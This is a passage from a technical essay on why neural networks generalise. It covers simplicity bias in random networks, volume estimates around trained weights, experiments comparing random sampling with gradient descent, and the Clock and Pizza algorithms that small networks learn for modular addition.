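With $b=-1$, the sum can exceed 0 only if both weights and both inputs are 1. Eight of the nine settings therefore give the constant 0, and the ninth gives AND. With $b=0$, four more settings give the constant 0 and the other five give five different functions. With $b=1$, four settings give the constant 1 and the other five give five new functions. In total, 12 settings produce the constant 0, 4 produce the constant 1, and the remaining 11 each produce a different function. No setting produces XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR would require $b\le 0$, $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$. Adding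 the last two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+b>-b\ge 0$, so the unit would also output 1 when both inputs are 1.

Constant 0 is three times as common as constant 1, though it is hard to see why it should count as simpler. The cause is that sums of exactly 0 are frequent on this grid and the rule sends them all to output 0. If we instead draw the parameters uniformly between −1 and 1, exact ties have probability zero and the shares change:

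| Function | Settings out of 27 | Share with continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 12 | 13/48 |
| Constant 1 | 4 | 13/48 |
| AND | 1 | 1/48 |
| NAND (the opposite of AND) | 0 | 1/48 |
| Ten others, including OR | 1 each | 2/48 each |
| XOR and its opposite | 0 | 0 |

The constant functions are still the most common, but OR is now twice as common as AND, even though swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and outputs turns each into the other. A function's volume therefore depends on how the architecture encodes its inputs as well as on how simple the function is.

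The bias also affects learning. Suppose the training data consist of (0, 0) and (1, 0), both labelled 0. Four functions fit, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs, and at least one setting on the grid computes each of them. Choosing evenly among these functions would give constant 0 a quarter of the time. But 15 of the 27 settings fit the data and 12 of those compute constant 0, so drawing settings at random until one fits would give constant 0 80 per cent of the time.

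### The simplicity bound

For larger networks nobody can list the settings, but information theory limits which functions can be common. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's table. Suppose $f$ has probability $P(f)$. Anyone who knows the map can give common functions short labels and rare ones long labels, so that the label of $f$ takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. That label, together with a description of the map, is enough to print the table. Hence

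$$K(f)\le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $c$ is roughly the length of the map's description. No program can compute $K(f)$ for every table, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues use a version with a computable stand-in $\tilde K$:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. If $a=1$, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are.

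The bound is useful only if the map is much easier to describe than a typical function it produces. Neural networks meet this condition because a short program can read in the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate it on every input. The map must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look complex to any practical measure. Valle-Pérez and colleagues call the requirement about pseudorandom outputs the least understood of their conditions.

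Their main stand-in is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. They write the function's outputs as one long string and count the new phrases a compressor must store to reproduce it. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 needs far fewer phrases than an irregular one.

They tested the bound on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. In samples of up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings, all the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the choice of distribution for the weights made little difference. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the probability of the $r$-th most common function was proportional to $1/r$. Extrapolated to all the functions, this curve implies probabilities that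 span 39 orders of magnitude, of which the samples could reveal at most about ten.

### Predicting which functions training finds

A link between probability and simplicity doesn't show that the bias makes trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether it does by varying the bias. They used the same seven-input problem and a ten-layer network of tanh units, and drew the weights from a normal distribution of width $\sigma_w$. Raising $\sigma_w$ pushes such a network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the simplicity bias weakens. The bias barely changes in ReLU networks, so earlier work could not run this test.

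The researchers estimated the prior $P(f)$, the probability of each function before training, from $10^8$ random draws of the weights at each width. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, and picking one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Networks with $\sigma_w=1$ did well on simple target functions, and networks with $\sigma_w=8$ did much worse on them. Both did badly on very complex ones.

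The surprise is that even at $\sigma_w=8$ the prior remains heavily biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The trouble is that the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined share is proportional to

$$2^K\times 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

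At $\alpha=1$ the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, which is close to the measured result for $\sigma_w=1$. At $\alpha=0.9$, functions of complexity 100 are collectively 512 times as likely as functions of complexity 10. A network needs a bias toward simple functions of about the right strength to generalise on simple targets, so many learners that prefer simple functions would still fail.

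Mingard and colleagues also predicted the results of training from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs matches $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=64$, this is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, they averaged this factor over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by the prior share of that level. This gave a predicted posterior, the distribution of complexity among networks that fit the data. The prediction matched the main features of the distribution they found in networks trained from 1,000 random starts, for several targets and training-set sizes and for both values of $\sigma_w$.

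This is the best evidence in this line of work that the prior matters, but it has a confound. The trained networks started from the same distribution that defined the prior, so changing $\sigma_w$ also changed where gradient descent began. In the linear networks of Woodworth and colleagues, the starting scale alone can change which solution gradient descent reaches. The poor results at $\sigma_w=8$ could therefore come partly from different training dynamics. Training dynamics are less likely to be the full explanation, because the successful prediction used only the prior and the functions' errors. But the prediction concerns levels of complexity, and two optimisers could match on those while tending to find different functions within each level.

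Mingard and colleagues report that the training runs led to many different functions from different starts, usually simpler than the target at $\sigma_w=1$ and more complex at $\sigma_w=8$. Simplicity bias can still make networks agree by making them accurate. If two networks with binary outputs are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10 per cent. When the target is complex and both networks do badly, the bias doesn't guarantee that they agree closely.

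They found a similar pattern in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, where larger $\sigma_w$ and greater depth both increased the error on new images. They could not compute the posterior for these networks, so their argument here relies on an analogy with the small system.

### How much room lies around one solution

For a large trained network, we can't estimate $P(f)$ by counting, because no random draw will reproduce it. We can instead measure the region around its trained weights where its behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the size of this region the local volume. They measure changes in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the altered network's output probabilities with the original's. The region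 contains every point reachable from the trained weights in a straight line along which the divergence stays below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. Its volume is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside it.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions, search along each for the distance $r$ at which the threshold is crossed, and average $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights (with a correction for the starting distribution). The estimate is right on average but nearly always far too small in practice. For example, an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 100 has an area of about 314. Along a direction at 45 degrees to the axes, the edge is only 1.41 away, which gives an estimate of about 6.3. Most of the area lies in directions close to the long axis, and random directions rarely point that way. With millions of dimensions the error is enormous. Scherlis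 and Belrose reduce it by sampling more often along directions that affect the network's behaviour less, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already records. Because the method is very unlikely to overestimate by much, they treat a larger estimate as a better one.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that, for the small language model Pythia 31M, a random draw would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is roughly 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store a weight, so the network can be specified with less information than the estimate implies. Either the true volume is larger, or the trained weights lie where the starting distribution puts very little probability. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

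Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. One comparison used two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was "poisoned" by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, then fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images also began to diverge. In Pythia, a language model, the volume shrank throughout training as the model learned more.

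These results agree with the volume hypothesis, but they measure the volume around only one solution at a time. A function's total share of weight space also depends on how many such regions produce it. Since functions that generalise badly vastly outnumber those that generalise well, they could together fill more of weight space even if each occupied a smaller region. The results also don't show whether gradient descent visits regions in proportion to their volume.

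Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function, describes the room around a solution by a different number. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ shrinks,

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For two weights with loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi c$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt c$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. When $c$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc shrinks a hundredfold and the strip only tenfold. A lower coefficient thus means that more of the weights, or combinations of them, are free to vary. A Bayesian learner with $N$ examples tolerates an excess loss of about $1/N$, so with enough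 data it will prefer the strip to the disc even if the disc started out larger.

For a network with $n$ weights, the learning coefficient is $n/2$ when the loss curves upwards in every direction, but other researchers find lower values in practice. Scherlis and Belrose found a slope of about $n/2$ when they varied their threshold. They suggest that KL divergence is a stricter measure than training loss, or that their Gaussian distribution limits how far the weights can move in directions that barely affect the loss. Local volume and the learning coefficient may therefore rank the same networks differently.

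### Simple by which measure?

The bound depends on the choice of $\tilde K$, and Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which isn't part of the function. Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeated their analysis with other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and the sensitivity of its output to small changes in the input. All of these correlated with probability, though they differed on some functions. This suggests that the bias isn't an artefact of one measure for functions on seven binary inputs.

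A deeper objection is that any preference can be made to look like a preference for simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that for any probability distribution, there is a code that gives the most likely outcomes the shortest descriptions. If we defined simplicity by the code that matches the network's own distribution, the claim that networks prefer simple functions would be empty. The claim has content here because the Lempel–Ziv measure was fixed in advance. The measure also can't be full Kolmogorov complexity, because a neural network is computable, and Putnam argued that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable pattern (reviewed in Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

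There is also a gap between being simple and being right. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem does the same for the simplicity of a single model within a large class. I think this is correct, and the theorem that Valle-Pérez and colleagues use bears it out. For a learner that draws weights at random and keeps those that fit all $m$ training examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

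$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $P(S)$ is the chance that random weights fit the training set $S$. Simplicity appears nowhere in it. The prior only has to give enough probability to functions that fit the data, whatever they are like. For 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, the bound for a convolutional network was 13.4 per cent and the actual error 2.3 per cent. Working backwards, this puts $P(S)$ at about $10^{-620}$, while fair coin flips would get every label right with probability $10^{-3010}$. The network's prior suits these images far better than chance, and simplicity is a plausible reason, provided the true labelling is itself simple.

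### From random networks to trained ones

The MNIST figure comes from a calculation for infinitely wide networks. As layers widen, the outputs of a random network on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, which makes it possible to approximate the probability of a given labelling. Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared this with direct sampling from a network with two layers of 784 units and found excellent agreement, but they could only compare sets of ten images because larger sets have too many labellings to count. Mingard and colleagues found that infinite-width calculations also closely matched their trained networks of width 40. Assuming infinite width is therefore a minor concern for these small tasks, but it is a serious one if practical networks succeed by learning new features, which this Gaussian-process calculation leaves out. Mingard and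 colleagues expect feature learning to explain much of the advantage of deep networks on large datasets.

To get from the prior to trained networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly. For one Boolean target, the probabilities of individual functions under training and under uniform sampling matched well, with some scatter. But they trained on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left only 1,024 functions that fit the training data, and they used Adam and a modified SGD because plain SGD failed to reach zero error. The match also became much worse when they assumed smaller weights. In their image experiments, the trained weights had about a tenth of the variance assumed in the calculation, which they took as a possible sign that SGD adds its own bias.

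Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training samples uniformly in this strict sense. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate low-loss regions in proportion to their volume, but favours some points over others within each region. Even this weaker claim needs care, because a region can have infinite volume. In the network with output $ab$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged, so the valley of perfect fits extends infinitely.

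Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, handle such valleys by adding a weak penalty on large weights and dividing out the part of the volume that grows equally for all functions as the penalty vanishes. They then ask which functions a network favours after very long training with random noise. For the product $ab$, no preference remains. For products of square matrices, the remaining volume favours matrices close to low rank. Gradient descent from very small initial weights also reaches this kind of solution, but for a different reason, so finding a low-rank solution does not show whether the optimiser or the volume produced it. In some ReLU networks, the volume favours functions too simple to be useful, and the outputs shrink towards zero. These results are for noise that is equally strong in all directions, which SGD's noise is not.

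Mingard and colleagues accept that recent progress in large language models probably owes much to biases that the optimiser adds during training. Repeated training runs can test whether the initial bias survives training at all. The most direct test of the volume account replaces gradient descent with guess and check, drawing random weights until they fit the training set. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this takes about $1/P(S)$ draws on average when the prior favours the target. For the 10,000 MNIST images that would be about $10^{620}$ draws, so such experiments have to use far smaller training sets.

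## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

Guess and check tests the volume account directly. If the sampled networks do as well on new examples, on average, as networks trained by gradient descent, we can explain generalisation without appealing to the optimiser. If they do worse, gradient descent must be favouring some of the parameter settings that fit the training data over others.

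These experiments use tiny training sets because random sampling takes so many attempts to find a network that fits the data. Flipping a fair coin for each of 32 two-class labels would get them all right, on average, once in about 4.3 billion attempts. Sampling from a network whose prior suits the data takes fewer attempts, but still a great many.

A clear difference in average accuracy between gradient descent and random sampling shows that gradient descent does not draw evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Equal average accuracy would be little evidence of convergence, because equally accurate networks can still make different mistakes.

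### A tie and two objections

Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that, on small training sets, guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. So did pattern search, an optimiser that computes no gradients. Pattern search still searches for better weights, so its success shows that a network can generalise without gradients. Only guess and check tests whether a network can generalise without an optimiser.

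Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit these images. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess and check stayed about the same, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not which output is largest.

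Large starting weights handicap SGD by making the loss tiny too early. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, drawing weights from [−1, 1] instead of [−0.2, 0.2] multiplies the outputs by $5^5 = 3{,}125$. If the correct class's output exceeds the other's by 0.003 at the smaller scale, the logistic loss on that example is 0.69, and training will keep widening the gap. At the larger scale, the gap is 9.4 and the loss is below 0.0001, so SGD has almost nothing to reduce. On this reading, the original experiment compared random networks with barely trained ones.

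The other objection concerns how to compare networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's outputs by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights), then grouped networks by the resulting loss. Within a group, wider sampled networks did better. But this norm can grow with width even when the function does not change. A 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10, so three such layers would shrink the normalised output a thousandfold. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, estimated on the training and test images. Within these groups, wider sampled networks did worse. Because the choice of normalisation reversed the result, they based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy.

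On that measure, SGD improved as networks became wider, while guess and check barely changed. The chance that a random network fitted the data didn't change with width either. Wider SGD networks also had a larger margin between the images and the decision boundary, which fits the theorems on margin maximisation. Greater depth made guess and check worse, and it made SGD either worse or no different. Peleg and Hein therefore attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

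Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already labelled all the training images correctly. In almost every case, further training improved their accuracy on new images. The resulting networks had about the same margins and accuracies as networks that SGD had trained from an ordinary start. This result is the experiment's closest test of convergence, since gradient descent moved different fitting solutions towards a common level of performance. It does not show whether the networks made the same mistakes. The experiment also used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, and with so few images an optimiser's bias towards particular solutions can matter unusually much.

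### What theory predicts for width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results about guess and check in matrix factorisation that apply at sizes too large to sample. The task is again to recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements to determine it on their own. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, $x$) has rank one only if $x$ is 4.

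Let a two-layer linear network with $k$ hidden units represent the matrix, so that each entry is

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} a_{il}\,b_{lj}.$$

Guess and check draws the $a$s and $b$s independently around zero, scaled so that the sum stays about the same size as $k$ grows. With one hidden unit, the matrix has rank one, so $x$ must be 4 to fit the three known entries. With very many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many small random terms and approaches a normal distribution. Any two entries are uncorrelated because their products differ in at least one factor, and the factors are independent and average zero. The entries therefore become independent in the limit, so fitting three of them doesn't change the distribution of the fourth, which stays centred on 0.

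The general theorem covers networks of any fixed depth whose activation function is anti-symmetric, such as the linear or tanh function. Fitting the data raises a sampled network's chance of generalising by an amount that shrinks to zero as the width $k$ grows. With normally distributed weights, this amount shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that gradient descent from very small initial weights nearly recovers the true matrix in the two-layer linear case, given suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues describe the two results together as the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

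Depth has the opposite effect. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many such matrices compounds the difference. If the strongest direction gained on the next by an average factor of 1.5 per layer (an invented figure), it would be 58 times as strong after ten layers and over 3,000 times as strong after twenty. The product of a deep linear network's layers is therefore nearly rank one even before the network is fitted to any data. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the true matrix has rank one and the measurements are suitable, the chance that a sample fitting those measurements generalises badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$ with depth $d$. The result assumes that each draw is rescaled so that the product keeps a fixed size. Their experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements showed both trends, including with an activation function that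 the theorems don't cover.

The depth theorem assumes a target that matches the bias exactly, and a preference for rank one would not obviously help with a target of higher rank. The width theorem fixes the permitted training error before the width grows, so guess and check might still work under a much stricter limit. The width theorem also doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. In its proof, each column of the matrix is a network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs have no nonzero entries in common, and a wide random network gives them unrelated outputs, but two images of a 7 overlap heavily, so the network tends to give them similar outputs. This is how the infinite-width calculations of Valle-Pérez and colleagues could still predict good results on MNIST.

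*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which random sampling must succeed. The sampled network is a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly between two limits. If a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely approximates the true function, we can copy it into $w$ units of each layer of the large network and give the other units negative biases so that they always output zero. The weights leading out of these silent units have no effect, so they can take any value. With $w=5$, $W=100$ and $D=10$, the large network has about 100,000 weights, but only about 6,000 (including biases) must stay within narrow ranges.

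Suppose each restricted weight can vary over a fraction $1/q$ of its full range. Ignoring the biases, the copies fill at least $q^{-wWD}$ of weight space. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, so the bad networks that fit fill at most that share on average. The good networks outweigh them once

$$tn > wWD\log q.$$

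Since $\log q$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$, the error of a sampled network is at most about $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Buzaglo and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for weights restricted to a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and to data with some wrong labels, but their bound is weaker.

This bound is consistent with the width theorem because it grows with $W$ and becomes useless if the network widens while the data stay fixed. Where the bound is small, sampled networks must agree on most inputs, because each is close to the same true function. They agree only in behaviour, and a sampled network need not contain the small network or anything like it, because the proof uses the copies only to show that enough good settings exist.

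### Measuring volumes with a random walk

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, makes larger training sets practical. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, uses it to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Each weight is either −1 or 1, so the total number of settings is finite. The algorithm works as follows:

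1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, and start from some weight setting.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\bigl(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\bigr)$, and otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply $g$ for the current pair by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
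5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace $f$ with $\sqrt f$ and continue. Stop when $f$ is almost exactly 1.

Random flips lead to common pairs far more often than to rare ones. Each visit raises the estimate for that pair, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. If 70 per cent test accuracy is estimated to be a thousand times as common as 80 per cent, the walk accepts a move from 80 to 70 only once in a thousand attempts. The walk visits all pairs equally often when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The researcher can then find the most common test accuracy among settings with no training errors, which is what guess and check would nearly always produce. The walk needs the test labels at every step, so it can measure volumes but can't replace training.

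Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. They limited the walks to at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracies around the peak. Even with these limits, the slowest estimate took 645 hours. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and three convolutional networks: a base network with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one with a hidden layer of 128 units instead of 64. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a gradient method designed for binary weights, using either the full dataset at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, in the order random sampling / GD / SGD.

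| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
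| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Both GD and SGD beat random sampling in every comparison. Averaged over the six rows, GD's lead falls from 26.8 points with 30 examples to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Between 30 and 300 examples, the lead shrinks in every row for both GD and SGD, but between 300 and 600 it grows in four of the twelve cases. Some SGD averages are imprecise, with a spread of 8 to 10 points in two of the MNIST cases.

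Part of the decline is unavoidable, because the difference in accuracy between two methods must shrink as both approach 100 per cent. But the trend in the ratio of their error rates depends on the dataset. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose between 30 and 600 examples for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The claim that gradient descent matters less as data grow therefore holds for the difference in accuracy, but not in general for the ratio of errors.

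### A result in the other direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that a typical network that fits the training data often does better on test data than a trained one. They treated the weights as the coordinates of atoms in a molecule and the training loss as the molecule's energy. They then used Wang–Landau sampling to estimate the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space, at each combination of training loss and test performance. For most tasks, they sampled using simulated molecular motion, which moves all the weights at once.

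In the MNIST experiment, a convolutional network with 362 weights and biases learned from 250 images. At a training loss of about 0.04, the highest-entropy networks had a test accuracy of around 0.76, while SGD reached 0.68. As a check, the team ran an ordinary molecular simulation at a low fixed temperature, which should drift towards the largest volume. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 0.76, even when comparing only moments with almost the same training loss. Sampling also did better than SGD at predicting house prices and classifying 40 points from two spirals. It was slightly better or about equal at predicting a property of polymers from the output of a pretrained language model.

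On a second spiral task, the team increased the width of a two-hidden-layer network from 30 to 1,000 units, and the advantage faded until it disappeared at 1,000. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD did much worse. Depth seems to have helped in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an earlier study of a small network on spiral data, where the test accuracy of typical fitting networks increased with depth. That agrees with the matrix theorem but not with Peleg and Hein's results on images.

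### Does the amount of data settle the dispute?

Pakman and colleagues propose that the earlier results conflicted because Peleg and Hein used very few examples and Yang and colleagues used many. With little data, the networks that fit the examples vary widely, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more data, typical networks that fit the examples are about as good as those gradient descent finds.

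Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found gradient learning ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points. Something other than the number of examples must therefore explain the difference between their results. It may be width, since the network with 362 parameters was far narrower than the binary ones. Greater width favoured gradient descent in Peleg and Hein's experiments and in the matrix theorem, and it removed the advantage of sampling in the spiral task. Among the binary networks, the wider one had a larger gap than the base one in eight of twelve comparisons.

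The results may also depend on how each study defines fitting. Peleg and Hein accept any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly, as do Pakman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues select networks by their training loss and confine the weights to a fixed range. With limited weights, a classifier can reach a very low loss only by separating the classes clearly, so their sampled networks may already have the large margins that SGD otherwise produces. They report that moderate changes to the range didn't alter the results qualitatively, but any finite range would have some such effect, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

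All these systems are also tiny. The largest training set in the binary experiments had 600 images, 1 per cent of the MNIST training set, and binary weights are unusual in practice. The table does not show whether the gap would close, level off or reverse with 60,000 images, and extrapolating is risky because the gap grew in four cases after 300 examples.

The experiments count against the strictest version of the volume account, in which gradient descent is only a fast way of drawing fitting networks at random. Trained binary networks did better than typical fitting ones, and the trained 362-parameter network did worse, so neither kind of training sampled fitting networks evenly. The results still allow a weaker version, in which volume accounts for part of the test accuracy. With 600 MNIST images, the typical fitting network of the base type scored 75 per cent, where blind guessing would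 score 10, and gradient descent added another 13.5 points. With 30 images, typical fitting networks were only 18.5 points above blind guessing, and gradient descent added 30.2. Pakman and colleagues also found that the spread of test accuracies among fitting networks narrowed as the training set grew, in every network and on both datasets. More data thus made randomly chosen solutions more alike in accuracy without an optimiser, as the data account would predict.

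## Small arithmetic tasks whose solutions can be read from the weights

Researchers train small networks on tasks whose mathematics they fully understand, then work out each network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity to see whether different networks reach their answers by the same steps. They most often use modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $n-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. For example, when $n=12$, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a 12-hour clock.

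*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used $n=59$, which allows only 3,481 input pairs, so a researcher can run all of them and record how every unit responds. In networks that have learned the task, most responses rise and fall in regular waves as $a$ or $b$ increases, so Fourier analysis (splitting a signal into waves) can identify each unit's frequency. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on 80 per cent of the pairs and kept only the networks that got all the other pairs right, which rules out networks that had only memorised the training pairs.

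### Adding angles or averaging points

Two algorithms for the task both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/n$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. For example, if $n=12$ and $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, and a network adding 1 and 3 places them at (0.866, 0.5) and (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found first, adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates according to the identities

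$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which here give (−0.5, 0.866), the point at 120 degrees. The last layer scores each candidate answer by how well its own position lines up with this point. The candidate 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.866, and the network outputs 4.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.433, 0.75). This point lies at 60 degrees, half the angle we want. The pair 7 and 9 also sums to 4, and its average, (−0.433, −0.75), lies directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network has to identify the line, whichever side of the centre the average falls on. It can do so by doubling the angle, using the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. For an average $(x,y)$, it computes

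$$|x|-|y|=-0.317,\qquad \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}=0.612.$$

These coordinates describe a point at about 117 degrees. The candidate 4 now scores 0.69, against 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 5, so the answer is again correct. Pizza doesn't need to multiply the inputs together, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

In their ideal forms, the two algorithms give candidate $c$ the scores

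$$\text{Clock: }\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n},\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

Pizza's extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. When $n$ is 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average to the centre, so Pizza cannot distinguish them even though their sums are 8 and 10. When $n$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to distinguish. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three circles gave 91.4 per cent.

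### What switches the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues discovered Pizza while comparing two one-layer transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism mixes information from different input positions, normally in proportions it computes from the inputs. This lets it multiply one input by another, as Clock requires. One transformer had normal attention and the other mixed its inputs in fixed proportions, and both reached 100 per cent accuracy.

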